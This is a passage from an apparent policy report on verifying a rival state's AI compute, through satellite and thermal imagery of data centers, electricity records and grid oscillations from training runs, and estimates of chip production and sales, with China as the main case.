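Lowering the threshold also increases the number of sites to find. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten). The first range was probably too low even then, because it left out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. Everlyn and colleagues now track more than 5,000 facilities outside China, with a combined capacity of about 87 GW, or an average of roughly 17 MW.

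### What false alarms cost

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when nearly all the buildings it examines are ordinary. A worked example shows the effect. Suppose a country has a million industrial and large commercial buildings, and 200 of them are AI data centers above 10 MW. Suppose also that the classifier catches all 200, and that an analyst needs 30 minutes to check each alarm against a sharper image. All these figures are assumptions, as are the false-positive rates in the table. The share of alarms that are real is then:

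real share = real sites ÷ (real sites + false-positive rate × ordinary buildings)

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real sites among all alarms | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 1 in 51 | 5,100 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 1 in 6 | 600 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 100 | 2 in 3 | 150 hours |

If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, 50 of every 51 alarms would be false. A small test could not show which row of the table applies. A classifier that raised no false alarms on 300 ordinary buildings could still have a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm.

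A government could afford the work in any of these cases. The 5,100 hours in the first row would take one analyst nearly three years, or a team of 50 less than three weeks. Images would cost more than labor if the government had to buy them. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent, sharp commercial image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $500 each, images for 10,200 alarms would cost about $5 million. The initial search would be more expensive, because a classifier that looks for cooling equipment needs fairly sharp images of every candidate building. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so imaging the whole country once would cost around $144 million even at the lowest commercial price of $15 per square kilometer. Skipping mountains, desert and farmland would greatly reduce the cost, and a government with its own satellites would not pay these prices.

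Alarms that stay ambiguous after a closer look are a bigger problem. If 2 percent of the 10,200 stayed ambiguous, the analyst would have about 200 suspicious buildings, as many as there are real data centers in the example. Baker and colleagues say that satellite and aerial images are especially useful for finding hidden data centers when inspectors can visit the suspect sites. Inspectors can't visit without the rival's cooperation, so the analyst has to check the remaining buildings with infrared images, intercepts or informants.

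For smaller data centers, almost every alarm would be false. To catch 1 MW sites, a classifier might flag every building with a central chiller. If 3 percent of buildings had one, as in the United States, it would raise about 30,000 alarms per million buildings. More analysts would not help much, because the data centers and the other buildings look the same from outside.

Mapping projects in other fields show that a worldwide search is possible when the target is distinctive. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used satellite images to map commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines worldwide and date their construction as far back as October 2017. The researchers trained their models on locations from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map, and built a second model to remove false positives. They describe the filtering in such projects as requiring considerable labor, even though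 wind turbines are easier to recognize than data centers, which look like large boxes with machinery around them. The Federation of American Scientists says that automated detection of data centers would need a large set of training images and a specially trained model, and considers it "primarily conceptual at present". Clymer's classifier is slightly more advanced than that, but it has been tested on a sample of sites, which is a much smaller task than searching a country.

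### Surveys that start from documents

No public group has surveyed a country for AI data centers by examining all its buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study, the most detailed public assessment of what satellite images reveal about data centers, follows two sites whose locations were already public, Ajman and Colossus 1, and does not look for new ones. It concludes that images are good for tracking construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. It covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities or business parks.

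The large public databases start with documents and use satellite images afterwards. Cleanview finds American projects through environmental permits, company websites, investor presentations, stock-market filings and local news, then uses satellite images to update their status (Construction Dive, 2026). Epoch AI works in much the same way.

Epoch AI has nevertheless discovered some sites from images. While looking for a building of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. Data centers tend to cluster where there is plenty of power and fiber-optic cable, so the area around a known site is a good place to search. A lone data center far from any known one would be much harder to find this way.

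When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, which it put at roughly 15 percent of the world's total. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, just below the 46 percent it gave for December 3.

Part of this growth came from known sites getting bigger. Epoch AI now counts 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, up from the 96 sites and 15.1 GW given earlier. Its figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 MW, about half of the total increase. A group that tracks the largest sites can therefore add a lot of compute to its total without finding a new one.

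The coverage figure is very uncertain because Epoch AI has no complete list of the world's AI data centers. Instead, it compares the compute at the sites it has located with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. The remaining compute may be missing because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, rather than because it is hidden. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

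The sites found by a document-based survey depend heavily on who publishes. An older Epoch AI database of AI computing clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. In early 2025 it covered 43 percent of Meta's compute, 20 percent of Microsoft's, 10 percent of Amazon's and none of Apple's, according to Epoch AI's *Coverage* page. It covered between 10 and 20 percent of the total AI performance that the market research firm IDC had estimated for China, but only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale there. If a rival stopped publishing, the database's coverage of its compute would fall toward zero, however large its data centers were.

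### Counting China's data centers

China is the most important test of these methods outside the United States. Published estimates of its capacity vary 15-fold, which Everlyn and colleagues attribute to scarce company filings and to most of the original sources being in Chinese. Their own total of 24 GW covers more than 60 operators.

Company filings cover only part of the Chinese market. GDS and VNET are the only Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, and they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's completed capacity and rents nearly all of it, so an analyst searching for buildings under ByteDance's name would find very few of the ones it uses.

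The count also depends on which stages of construction it includes. The total of 24 GW excludes about 20 GW of projects with a scheduled completion date and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Including both would roughly triple the total, to about 74 GW. Counting only the capacity in use would lower it, because vacancy rates in China are high.

Other counts measure computing performance instead of electricity. Chinese officials use exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second). A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, put the country's total at 246 exaflops in June 2024, including ordinary computing, AI computing and supercomputers. The government's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, including 105 for AI.

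For *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit, searched Chinese-language sources for projects that the sources call "intelligent computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and describe as serving AI. They found 207 owned by Chinese organizations, two of them abroad. These projects total 750 exaflops for AI alone, more than seven times the government's AI target.

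| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, June 2024 | Computing of all kinds | 246 exaflops |
| Government target for 2025 | Computing of all kinds, with 105 exaflops for AI | 300 exaflops |
| IDC and Inspur, 2024 | AI chips, by their 16-bit performance | 725 exaflops |
| Strider and SCSP, early 2025 | 106 operating and 101 announced AI centers, at full planned size | 750 exaflops |
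| Everlyn and colleagues, September 2026 | Completed data centers of all kinds | 24 GW |

Strider and SCSP give two main reasons for the gap between their total and the official one. They counted the full planned size of every project, although some may take five to ten years to reach it. They also could not tell which numerical format each published figure used. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Strider and SCSP assume that a chip's 16-bit speed is about twice its 32-bit speed, but the difference can be far larger on AI chips. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give a 16-bit speed about 15 times the standard 32-bit speed. Two analysts who agree on every chip in a building could therefore publish very different totals if they use different formats.

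Strider and SCSP's total is almost equal to that of IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, but mostly by coincidence. IDC and Inspur measured the performance of AI chips, while more than half of the Strider and SCSP total comes from centers that had only been announced. The centers that Strider and SCSP list as operating account for about 350 exaflops, and even that figure includes unfinished phases. Their count would also have missed AI chips in an ordinary cloud data center that nobody described as an AI center.

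Comparing two counts of China's AI computing centers gives a rough idea of how much a search of public sources finds. An analyst at a consultancy linked to China's industry ministry said that the country had started or finished more than 250 centers by mid-2024. Strider and SCSP used the government's definition and had until March 2025 to look, but found 207, including projects that had only been announced. If the analyst's number is right, they missed at least a sixth of the centers. But that number may be too high, and nobody outside China has published a list that would settle the question.

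None of these totals shows how much of the 24 GW serves AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 1.12 million AI chips are attributed to China. Cottier and Bye's estimates for Horinger imply roughly 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, the chips would need about 1.7 GW, or 7 percent of the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues mapped. Even if China had twice as many chips, most of its data center capacity would be used for other purposes. An observer who found every data center in the country would still have to work out which ones contain AI chips. The amount of cooling on each roof helped with this at Horinger, but it would help less where a small AI cluster shares a building with ordinary servers.

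Designated hubs can help narrow the search, but some data centers are outside them. China's "East Data, West Compute" policy names eight regions for large data centers, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and the area around Beijing. The government wanted 60 percent of new computing capacity to go to these regions, which would still leave 40 percent elsewhere. Strider and SCSP found at least one AI center in every province and region of mainland China except Tibet. Shandong and Hubei, which are not hubs, were among the ten regions with the most AI centers.

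Many of these centers are also small. The 94 operating centers with a published figure average about 3.7 exaflops. If those are 16-bit figures, the average center has around 3,800 H100e and draws roughly 4 to 8 MW, depending on its chips. That is below the 10 MW threshold at which Clymer's classifier succeeded, so a satellite search with the same threshold would probably miss most of the centers on the list, although the larger ones hold a disproportionate share of the chips.

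## Heat and electricity as signs of activity

The cooling equipment at a site shows how much electricity its computers could use. An observer has to measure the site's heat or electricity to find out how much the computers are using, or whether a suspicious building contains computers at all.

Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, so one that draws 150 MW, including power for fans and pumps, releases about 150 MW of heat. Satellites can photograph some of this heat without the rival's permission, but the images show only roughly how much there is. Electricity meters are far more accurate, but they belong to the rival or its utilities.

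### Thermal images from orbit

All objects give off infrared light, and warmer objects give off more. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, they emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers. Air absorbs much of the infrared spectrum but is fairly transparent from 3 to 5 micrometers and from 8 to 14, so thermal satellites use one of these bands. They also work at night, since they don't need sunlight. Clouds block both bands, so a cloudy region may go weeks without a usable image.

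The US government's Landsat satellites provide free thermal images in the longer band, with pixels about 100 meters across. Each satellite passes over a given place every 16 days. One pixel covers 10,000 square meters, five times the area of a building that could hold 10,000 H100e, so it blends the building's heat with that of the surrounding parking lots and fields. Landsat is therefore more useful for monitoring a large campus than a single small building.

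Commercial images are much sharper. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. At that resolution, the same small building would fill about 160 pixels. The chillers, transformers and electrical yards in use at Rockdale appear warmer than the idle ones, so an analyst can tell which parts of the campus are running. The company did not say when its satellite took the image, and it did not compare the image with the site's metered electricity use.

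SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal satellite images often show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. It also claims that monitoring can continue "regardless of weather", which is impossible because clouds block the view. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that a future group of satellites could photograph a site up to 20 times a day. More frequent passes would help with broken cloud but not with a week of solid overcast.

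Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. An observer would therefore use sharp thermal images mainly to check buildings already under suspicion, such as those that a satellite search left ambiguous. The images would be especially useful at a site like Meta's in Huntsville, where observers could not tell from the fans whether any servers were on.

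### Why heat is a poor power meter

Only a small part of a data center's heat leaves as infrared light. A surface at 37°C emits about 64 watts per square meter more than one at 27°C. If the whole 2,000-square-meter roof of a 10 MW data center were 10°C warmer than its surroundings, it would emit about 0.13 MW of extra infrared light, or 1.3 percent of the site's heat. Nearly all the rest would leave in warm air or water vapor, which a thermal camera barely detects.

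The camera therefore measures the equipment's surface temperature, which is an unreliable guide to how much heat is passing through. When servers work harder, the cooling system may run its fans faster, which removes more heat without making the equipment much warmer. Wind also cools surfaces, and bare metal emits so little infrared that it looks colder than it is. Night images are usually easier to interpret because the midday sun can deliver up to 2 MW to the same roof, many times the extra infrared that the warm roof emits.

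These problems matter less when the analyst compares similar machines in one image. Ten identical chillers in a row are exposed to the same wind and sunshine, so if six are warm, those six are probably running. Comparing images of one site from several similar nights can also show when a new building starts up. Heat is good evidence of whether equipment is on, but to convert it to megawatts, the analyst would need images of similar sites with known electricity use.

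### The gas turbines in Memphis

In 2025, thermal images settled a public dispute over how many gas turbines were running at xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit that opposed the turbines, showed 35 at the site. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the city's mayor then said that only 15 of them were running. On April 24 the group arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 running. In a press release two weeks later, SELC (2025) described this as "nearly all of the 35 turbines".

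Turbines are unusually easy to check with thermal imaging because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, while a working chiller may be only a few degrees warmer. Thermal images can show how many turbines are running but not how much power they produce, since a turbine at half power is also hot. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used a thermal drone in January 2026 and found some of one site's 15 permitted turbines running. Such a flight would not be possible over a state that had closed its airspace.

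The same site shows how on-site power can mislead an observer who relies on grid records. Colossus 1 began operating in July 2024 with a grid connection of 8 MW, which the local utility raised to 150 MW in November, according to DatacenterDynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. Its reported capacity at that time was 150 MW. Perfect grid records from the first few months would have shown at most 8 MW, about 5 percent of that capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly simple way to defeat electricity monitoring at any scale.

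But generating power on site creates other evidence. A gas turbine turns roughly 35 to 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so producing 100 MW releases 150 to 190 MW of waste heat, on top of the 100 MW from the data center itself. The turbines also need a gas supply, and they are loud. At Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2, neighbors' noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running, according to SELC. A later lawsuit put the number of those turbines at 27 (summarized in Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*).

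Satellites can also detect pollution from turbines, but the evidence is weaker. SELC cites a study based on NASA data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis. The city also has highways and factories, so an analyst who didn't already know about the turbines would have had trouble tracing such a small increase to them.

### Reconstructing the supply to a site

Power lines and substations are large, stand in the open and change slowly. An analyst can estimate a line's voltage from the size of its towers and insulators, then use the voltage and number of lines to estimate the maximum power that can reach a site. The site may use less, because utilities build spare capacity. The estimate is most informative when the lines serve only one customer.

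The CIA used this kind of evidence in 1958 to estimate the electricity supply to Soviet atomic plants in the Urals. The amount of bomb material a plant could produce was directly proportional to the power it used. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by Lowenhaupt in the agency's internal journal, describes the work. The agency was interested in a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet government kept the region's electricity system secret, and the only serious studies of the whole network available were two German intelligence reports from 1944.

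In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the power supply of the Boston area, showed Henry Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room for the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations covered a wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing. Reeves did not know what the diagram's symbols meant, how much of the Urals it covered or which direction was north.

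Reeves started with a large panel in one corner, where the arrangement of transmission lines matched a drawing of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had reported two 220-kilovolt (kV) lines from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, the region's main city, so he could identify that substation and then its neighbors. He could also check what the symbols meant. A British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957 and learned that they had five and eight generators, and the panels where Reeves expected those stations had five and eight matching symbols.

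Working out the rest took about five months. Reeves remembered using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also had pictures from camera balloons that had drifted over the region. Power lines appeared in them as cleared strips through the forest.

One of the most important clues was the length of a 220 kV line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station to Sverdlovsk, which a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. Photographs from a balloon recovered from the water near Iceland showed that the line bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Lowenhaupt concluded that the power station existed only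 to supply the two atomic sites.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent, through three 220 kV lines and seven 110 kV lines. He put the Kyshtym reactor at 150 MW, give or take 30 percent, and the Nizhnyaya Tura complex at up to 100 MW. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. Analysts concluded that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10 percent too high. Nizhnyaya Tura turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so analysts could not use the flight to check the 150 MW estimate.

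The U-2 check was also an estimate, made from photographs of power equipment, so it supports Reeves's map of the network more strongly than his power estimates. His task was also easier in some respects than a search for AI data centers, because he knew where the plants were, they were very large, and the Soviets had built power stations and lines mainly to serve them. An analyst today can see the lines in satellite images, without relying on balloons or prisoners' reports. But if a data center shares a substation with a city and several factories, the images do not show how the power is divided among them.

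### Electricity records and similar customers

Utility records show how much electricity each customer uses hour by hour, and an AI data center usually has a high load that stays steady day and night. A government could search its own utilities' records for this pattern, but to search a rival's, it would need the utilities' help or would have to steal the data. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the need for the utilities' help a serious obstacle in hostile settings.

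Even complete records would leave many candidates, because other customers use electricity in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures on 137 cryptocurrency mines, which have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, with individual sites as large as 500 MW. That total is about half the combined facility power of the 96 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database. The table compares AI data centers with some other customers an analyst might mistake for them.

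| Customer | How it resembles an AI data center | What might tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Steady load, rows of computers and fans | Often shuts down when electricity is expensive |
| Aluminum smelter | Steady load, often of hundreds of megawatts | Very long, narrow buildings and deliveries of alumina |
| Chip factory | Steady load and a large cooling plant | Tanks for gases and chemicals |
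| Steel mill with electric furnaces | Large, sudden changes in load | Scrap yards and irregular changes |
| Hospital or cold-storage warehouse | Steady load of around 1 MW, with similar chillers | Patients and visitors, or refrigerated trucks |

An analyst can rule out a smelter or a steel mill with an ordinary satellite image. Bitcoin mines are much harder to rule out because, like AI data centers, they use chips that turn electricity into heat, so thermal images do not help tell the two apart. The Rockdale site that SatVu used to demonstrate its data center monitoring is a bitcoin mine. Some mining companies have converted their sites to AI, so even a correct identification can go out of date.

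Small sites are hard to distinguish from the many other electricity customers like them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 100 kW data center resembles millions of ordinary American businesses that have refrigeration or operate around the clock.

### A 150 MW site in provincial statistics

Analysts can also look for an unexplained load using a rival's published statistics. While Reeves was mapping power lines, CIA economists tried to estimate how much electricity the Urals generated and how much ordinary consumers there used. Subtracting the second number from the first would leave the supply to the atomic plants. CIA managers doubted that either method, or even both together, would give reliable results.

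Subtraction works best when the hidden load is a large part of the total. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, which drew on satellite photographs, estimated that about 6,500 MW of generating capacity was available in the region. Reeves's figures for the three atomic sites add up to as much as 1,250 MW, about a fifth of that capacity.

A modern AI site would usually be a much smaller part of its region. Suppose a province uses 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, roughly the average for a Chinese province, and a new data center there draws 150 MW around the clock. On the figures given earlier, that is enough for 100,000 to 150,000 H100e. Its yearly use would be:

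150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.31 TWh

The data center would raise the province's consumption by 0.44 percent. If the province's demand was already growing by 5 percent a year, or 15 TWh, the data center would account for about a twelfth of the year's total growth. A forecast of the province's ordinary demand that was accurate to within 1 percent could still be off by 3 TWh, more than two such data centers would use.

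A modest change in heavy industry would affect the electricity statistics as much as the data center would. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours, so the data center would use as much electricity as a smelter producing 97,000 tonnes a year. If a large smelter in the province cut production by that amount when the data center opened, total consumption would not change.

Figures for smaller areas would be much more revealing:

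| Area | Yearly consumption before the site opens | Increase from a 150 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Province | 300 TWh | 0.44 percent |
| Prefecture | 30 TWh | 4.4 percent |
| County | 3 TWh | 44 percent |

A 44 percent jump would be obvious, and the analyst could then look through satellite images of the county for new buildings. But the rival would have to publish accurate county figures, and it could stop as soon as it realized how others were using them. Provincial figures would help only with much larger projects. A site drawing 1,000 MW would add 8.8 TWh a year, or 2.9 percent, to the provincial total, which might stand out if demand were otherwise steady. Statistics would also miss a site with its own generators if the rival left their output out of its totals.

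### Power swings from training

The evidence so far can show that a site is using a lot of power, but it shows almost nothing about what the computers are doing. Rapid changes in the load might show whether they are training a large model, because training makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, 2025) explains why power use swings during training. Training runs in short rounds, and in each one every chip first processes its share of the data at close to full power. The chips then combine their results so that all of them have the same updated model, and their power can fall almost to idle while they wait for data from one another. Because all the chips wait at the same time, the drops add up instead of averaging out. Pauses to save a copy of the model have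 a similar effect but happen less often.

In measurements from a large training job on Nvidia H100s, most of the variation in power use had a frequency between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three per second. Choukse and colleagues say that the largest jobs can cause swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. Chips that answer customers' questions respond to many separate requests, so their power use is less likely to rise and fall together.

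Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume in their model that power falls by an average of 30 percent when chips exchange results. If the power draw of a whole 150 MW site fell by that much, its load would swing by about 45 MW. The actual swing would be smaller, since the power used by cooling and other equipment would not follow every change. Ko and Zhu also model fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller set of data. Power swings during fine-tuning typically occur at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, which overlaps with the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz they use for full training, so an observer could not tell the two apart by frequency alone.

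Other electricity customers also cause rapid changes in load. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that an official at the body responsible for grid reliability in Texas compared the load of AI data centers to that of steel mills. The load from training varies more regularly than that of an electric furnace, which may be the best way to tell them apart.

### How far the swings travel

A swing in demand slightly changes the voltage and timing of the current on the surrounding grid. Grid operators track these changes with phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that take many synchronized readings per second. According to NASPI, a US program for grid sensors, operators have installed PMUs widely to detect slow oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers much of the range that training produces. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, warns that PMUs can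 miss or distort faster oscillations. Recording the full electrical waveform would capture those too, but it produces far more data.

A slow oscillation in one power plant's output can spread across an entire grid. On January 11, 2019, a faulty measurement at a Florida plant caused a steam turbine's valves to close and reopen about every four seconds. The plant's output swung by about 200 MW for 18 minutes, according to *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a report by NERC, the organization that oversees North American grid reliability. Sensors recorded the oscillation across the entire eastern grid, and power flows in New England, well over 1,000 kilometers away, swung by about 50 MW.

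The oscillation spread so far partly because of its frequency. A large grid has natural frequencies at which its generators tend to swing against one another, and the turbine's 0.25 Hz fell within the eastern grid's main band of 0.16 to 0.33 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives typical AI training rounds as one to ten seconds long, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, a range that includes this band. In its simulation of a standard test grid, changing the length of a round by less than a second reduced the disturbance by a factor of 7.4. A distant sensor could therefore record very different signals from two identical data centers, and an observer would need a good model of the rival's grid to estimate the size of either.

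Measurements from a real data center suggest a much shorter range. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines a 100 MW site in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, whose load was swinging by 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz. The swings were obvious on the line that supplied the area, but they then spread over so many lines and transformers that the nearest power plant showed no relevant response. A more sensitive search might have found a trace farther away, since the study was looking for effects on generators. The site was on the same eastern grid as the Florida plant, but 0.4 Hz is outside that grid's main band.

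Dominion's engineers also had trouble interpreting the swings, even with sensors at the substation. The swings appeared right after a power line failed, so they first looked like a sign of an unstable grid, but longer records showed that the data center had been producing them before the failure. Their frequency also changed over the year, from 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 to 0.2 Hz for most of the period and 0.4 Hz the next summer. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the computers were running, so these changes could reflect different training jobs or something else.

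Foreign observers would have far fewer sensors than grid operators. One of the most useful systems in the Florida case was a research network whose recorders plug into wall outlets, so a state could in principle put one in its embassy. The recorder would have to be on the same grid as the data center, because each grid's current is timed independently. A single recorder would also give little information about where a signal came from. NERC found that most tools failed to locate the source in 2019, and operators confirmed it only hours after the oscillation ended. Operators can do better with many sensors on their own network. ISO-NE (2019), which runs New England's grid, says its software had correctly identified the sources of several hundred oscillations since September 2017.

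### How smoothing removes the signal

Data center operators have their own reasons to reduce these swings, which can damage power plants and break utilities' limits on how quickly a customer's load may change. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

- Software can give the chips extra calculations to do while they wait, which keeps their power high. Their version slowed training by less than 5 percent but needed a lot of additional processor capacity.
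- Nvidia's GB200 servers can set a minimum power level for each chip. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy.
- Batteries in the server racks can charge when the chips wait and discharge when they work. This wastes little energy but adds to the cost of the equipment.

All three smoothing methods have limits. The GB200 setting still allows power to vary by at least 20 percent of the chip's rating, so it could not keep a 100 MW job within a 10 MW range. Batteries large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining batteries with one of the other two methods. Operators are also trying smoothing outside the laboratory. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software version on a large training cluster.

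As more data centers smooth their power draw, the best outside evidence of training will weaken, even where nobody is trying to hide anything. A strong, regular swing in a large data center's power draw would still be good evidence that its chips were working on one job. But a steady draw could mean either that the site was answering customers' queries or that it was training a model while batteries in the racks evened out the load.

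Smoothing does not hide the site's total electricity use or its heat. Methods that run useless calculations on the chips increase both, so an analyst who estimated compute from power use would overestimate the amount of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when a well-resourced state may be trying to mislead the observer. The paper suggests that temporary access to the operator's code would make this more feasible, because inspectors could record the power patterns of known jobs for comparison.

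## Counting chips: production, sales and smuggling

A small AI center that a satellite search would miss still contains chips that somebody made, sold and delivered. An observer can therefore estimate a rival's compute without finding its buildings, by adding up the chips that factories have produced and subtracting those with known owners:

compute unaccounted for = compute produced − compute traced to owners

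If the production figure is complete, and the listed owners really have their chips, the remainder is the most that anyone could have hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten made this calculation in mid-2026 with the Epoch AI data, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had other owners.

The Chinese total of 1.12 million is almost certainly in H100e, although Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's purchases of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, at almost $18 billion. At about $12,000 each, that would be 1.5 million H20s. This is more than the total, but these H20s have only about 220,000 H100e of compute. China therefore has more AI chips than the total suggests, and they probably need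 more power than the 1.7 GW calculated earlier.

The table combines these figures with an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Compute (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71 percent |
| Other traced owners | 1.4 million | 7 percent |
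| Companies based in China, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 5.5 percent |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 16.6 percent |

### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but those with public shareholders have to report revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for "compute", divides it among chip models using comments from Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides by an average price:

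chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × share of this model ÷ average price

The H20 is a useful example because Nvidia made it for China. Nvidia's compute revenue between February 2024 and January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of such revenue came from hardware and about 13 percent from H20s, at an average price of about $12,200. That gives:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.13 ÷ $12,200 = 1.06 million H20s

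Reuters reported that analysts had estimated about 1 million H20s for 2024. This figure and Epoch AI's are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took some of its H20 prices from Reuters.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a better check when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figure is 8 percent too high and the Blackwell figure 15 percent too low, so the total is nearly right. However, Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's figures.

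The errors can be much larger when a company discloses less. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large data centers and assumptions about what share of Amazon's chips they held. A month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Errors in estimates for a secretive rival would probably be closer to this one than to those for Nvidia.

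Most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. The database counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It leaves out smaller chip designers, which Epoch AI believes account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and gaming chips, which some AI developers use.

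These errors affect unaccounted compute proportionally more than total production. If true production were 10 percent higher than 20.2 million H100e and the traced amount stayed the same, unaccounted compute would rise from 4.5 million to 6.5 million H100e, or by almost half.

Production has also grown quickly since Koopmanschap and Barten made their calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the companies it covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, about half of their total sales through the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, 2026 would add 25 million H100e, bringing the total to around 45 million. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPU chips it makes for Google. If observers could still trace only 78 percent of the total, about 10 million H100e would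 be unaccounted for, even if nobody had hidden any chips.

### Why untraced chips are not necessarily hidden

A chip can be untraced simply because its owner is too small for anyone to have looked into. The "Other" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers everyone except the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this group as a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and they expect that further research could trace many of its chips. They think about a million might then remain untraced, and a later section uses that figure as an upper bound on the size of a secret project.

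Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100e to China. It infers that Chinese companies bought these chips, for example because Nvidia designed the model for sale in China. It does not break the total down by company, and an observer would still have to find the buildings that house them.

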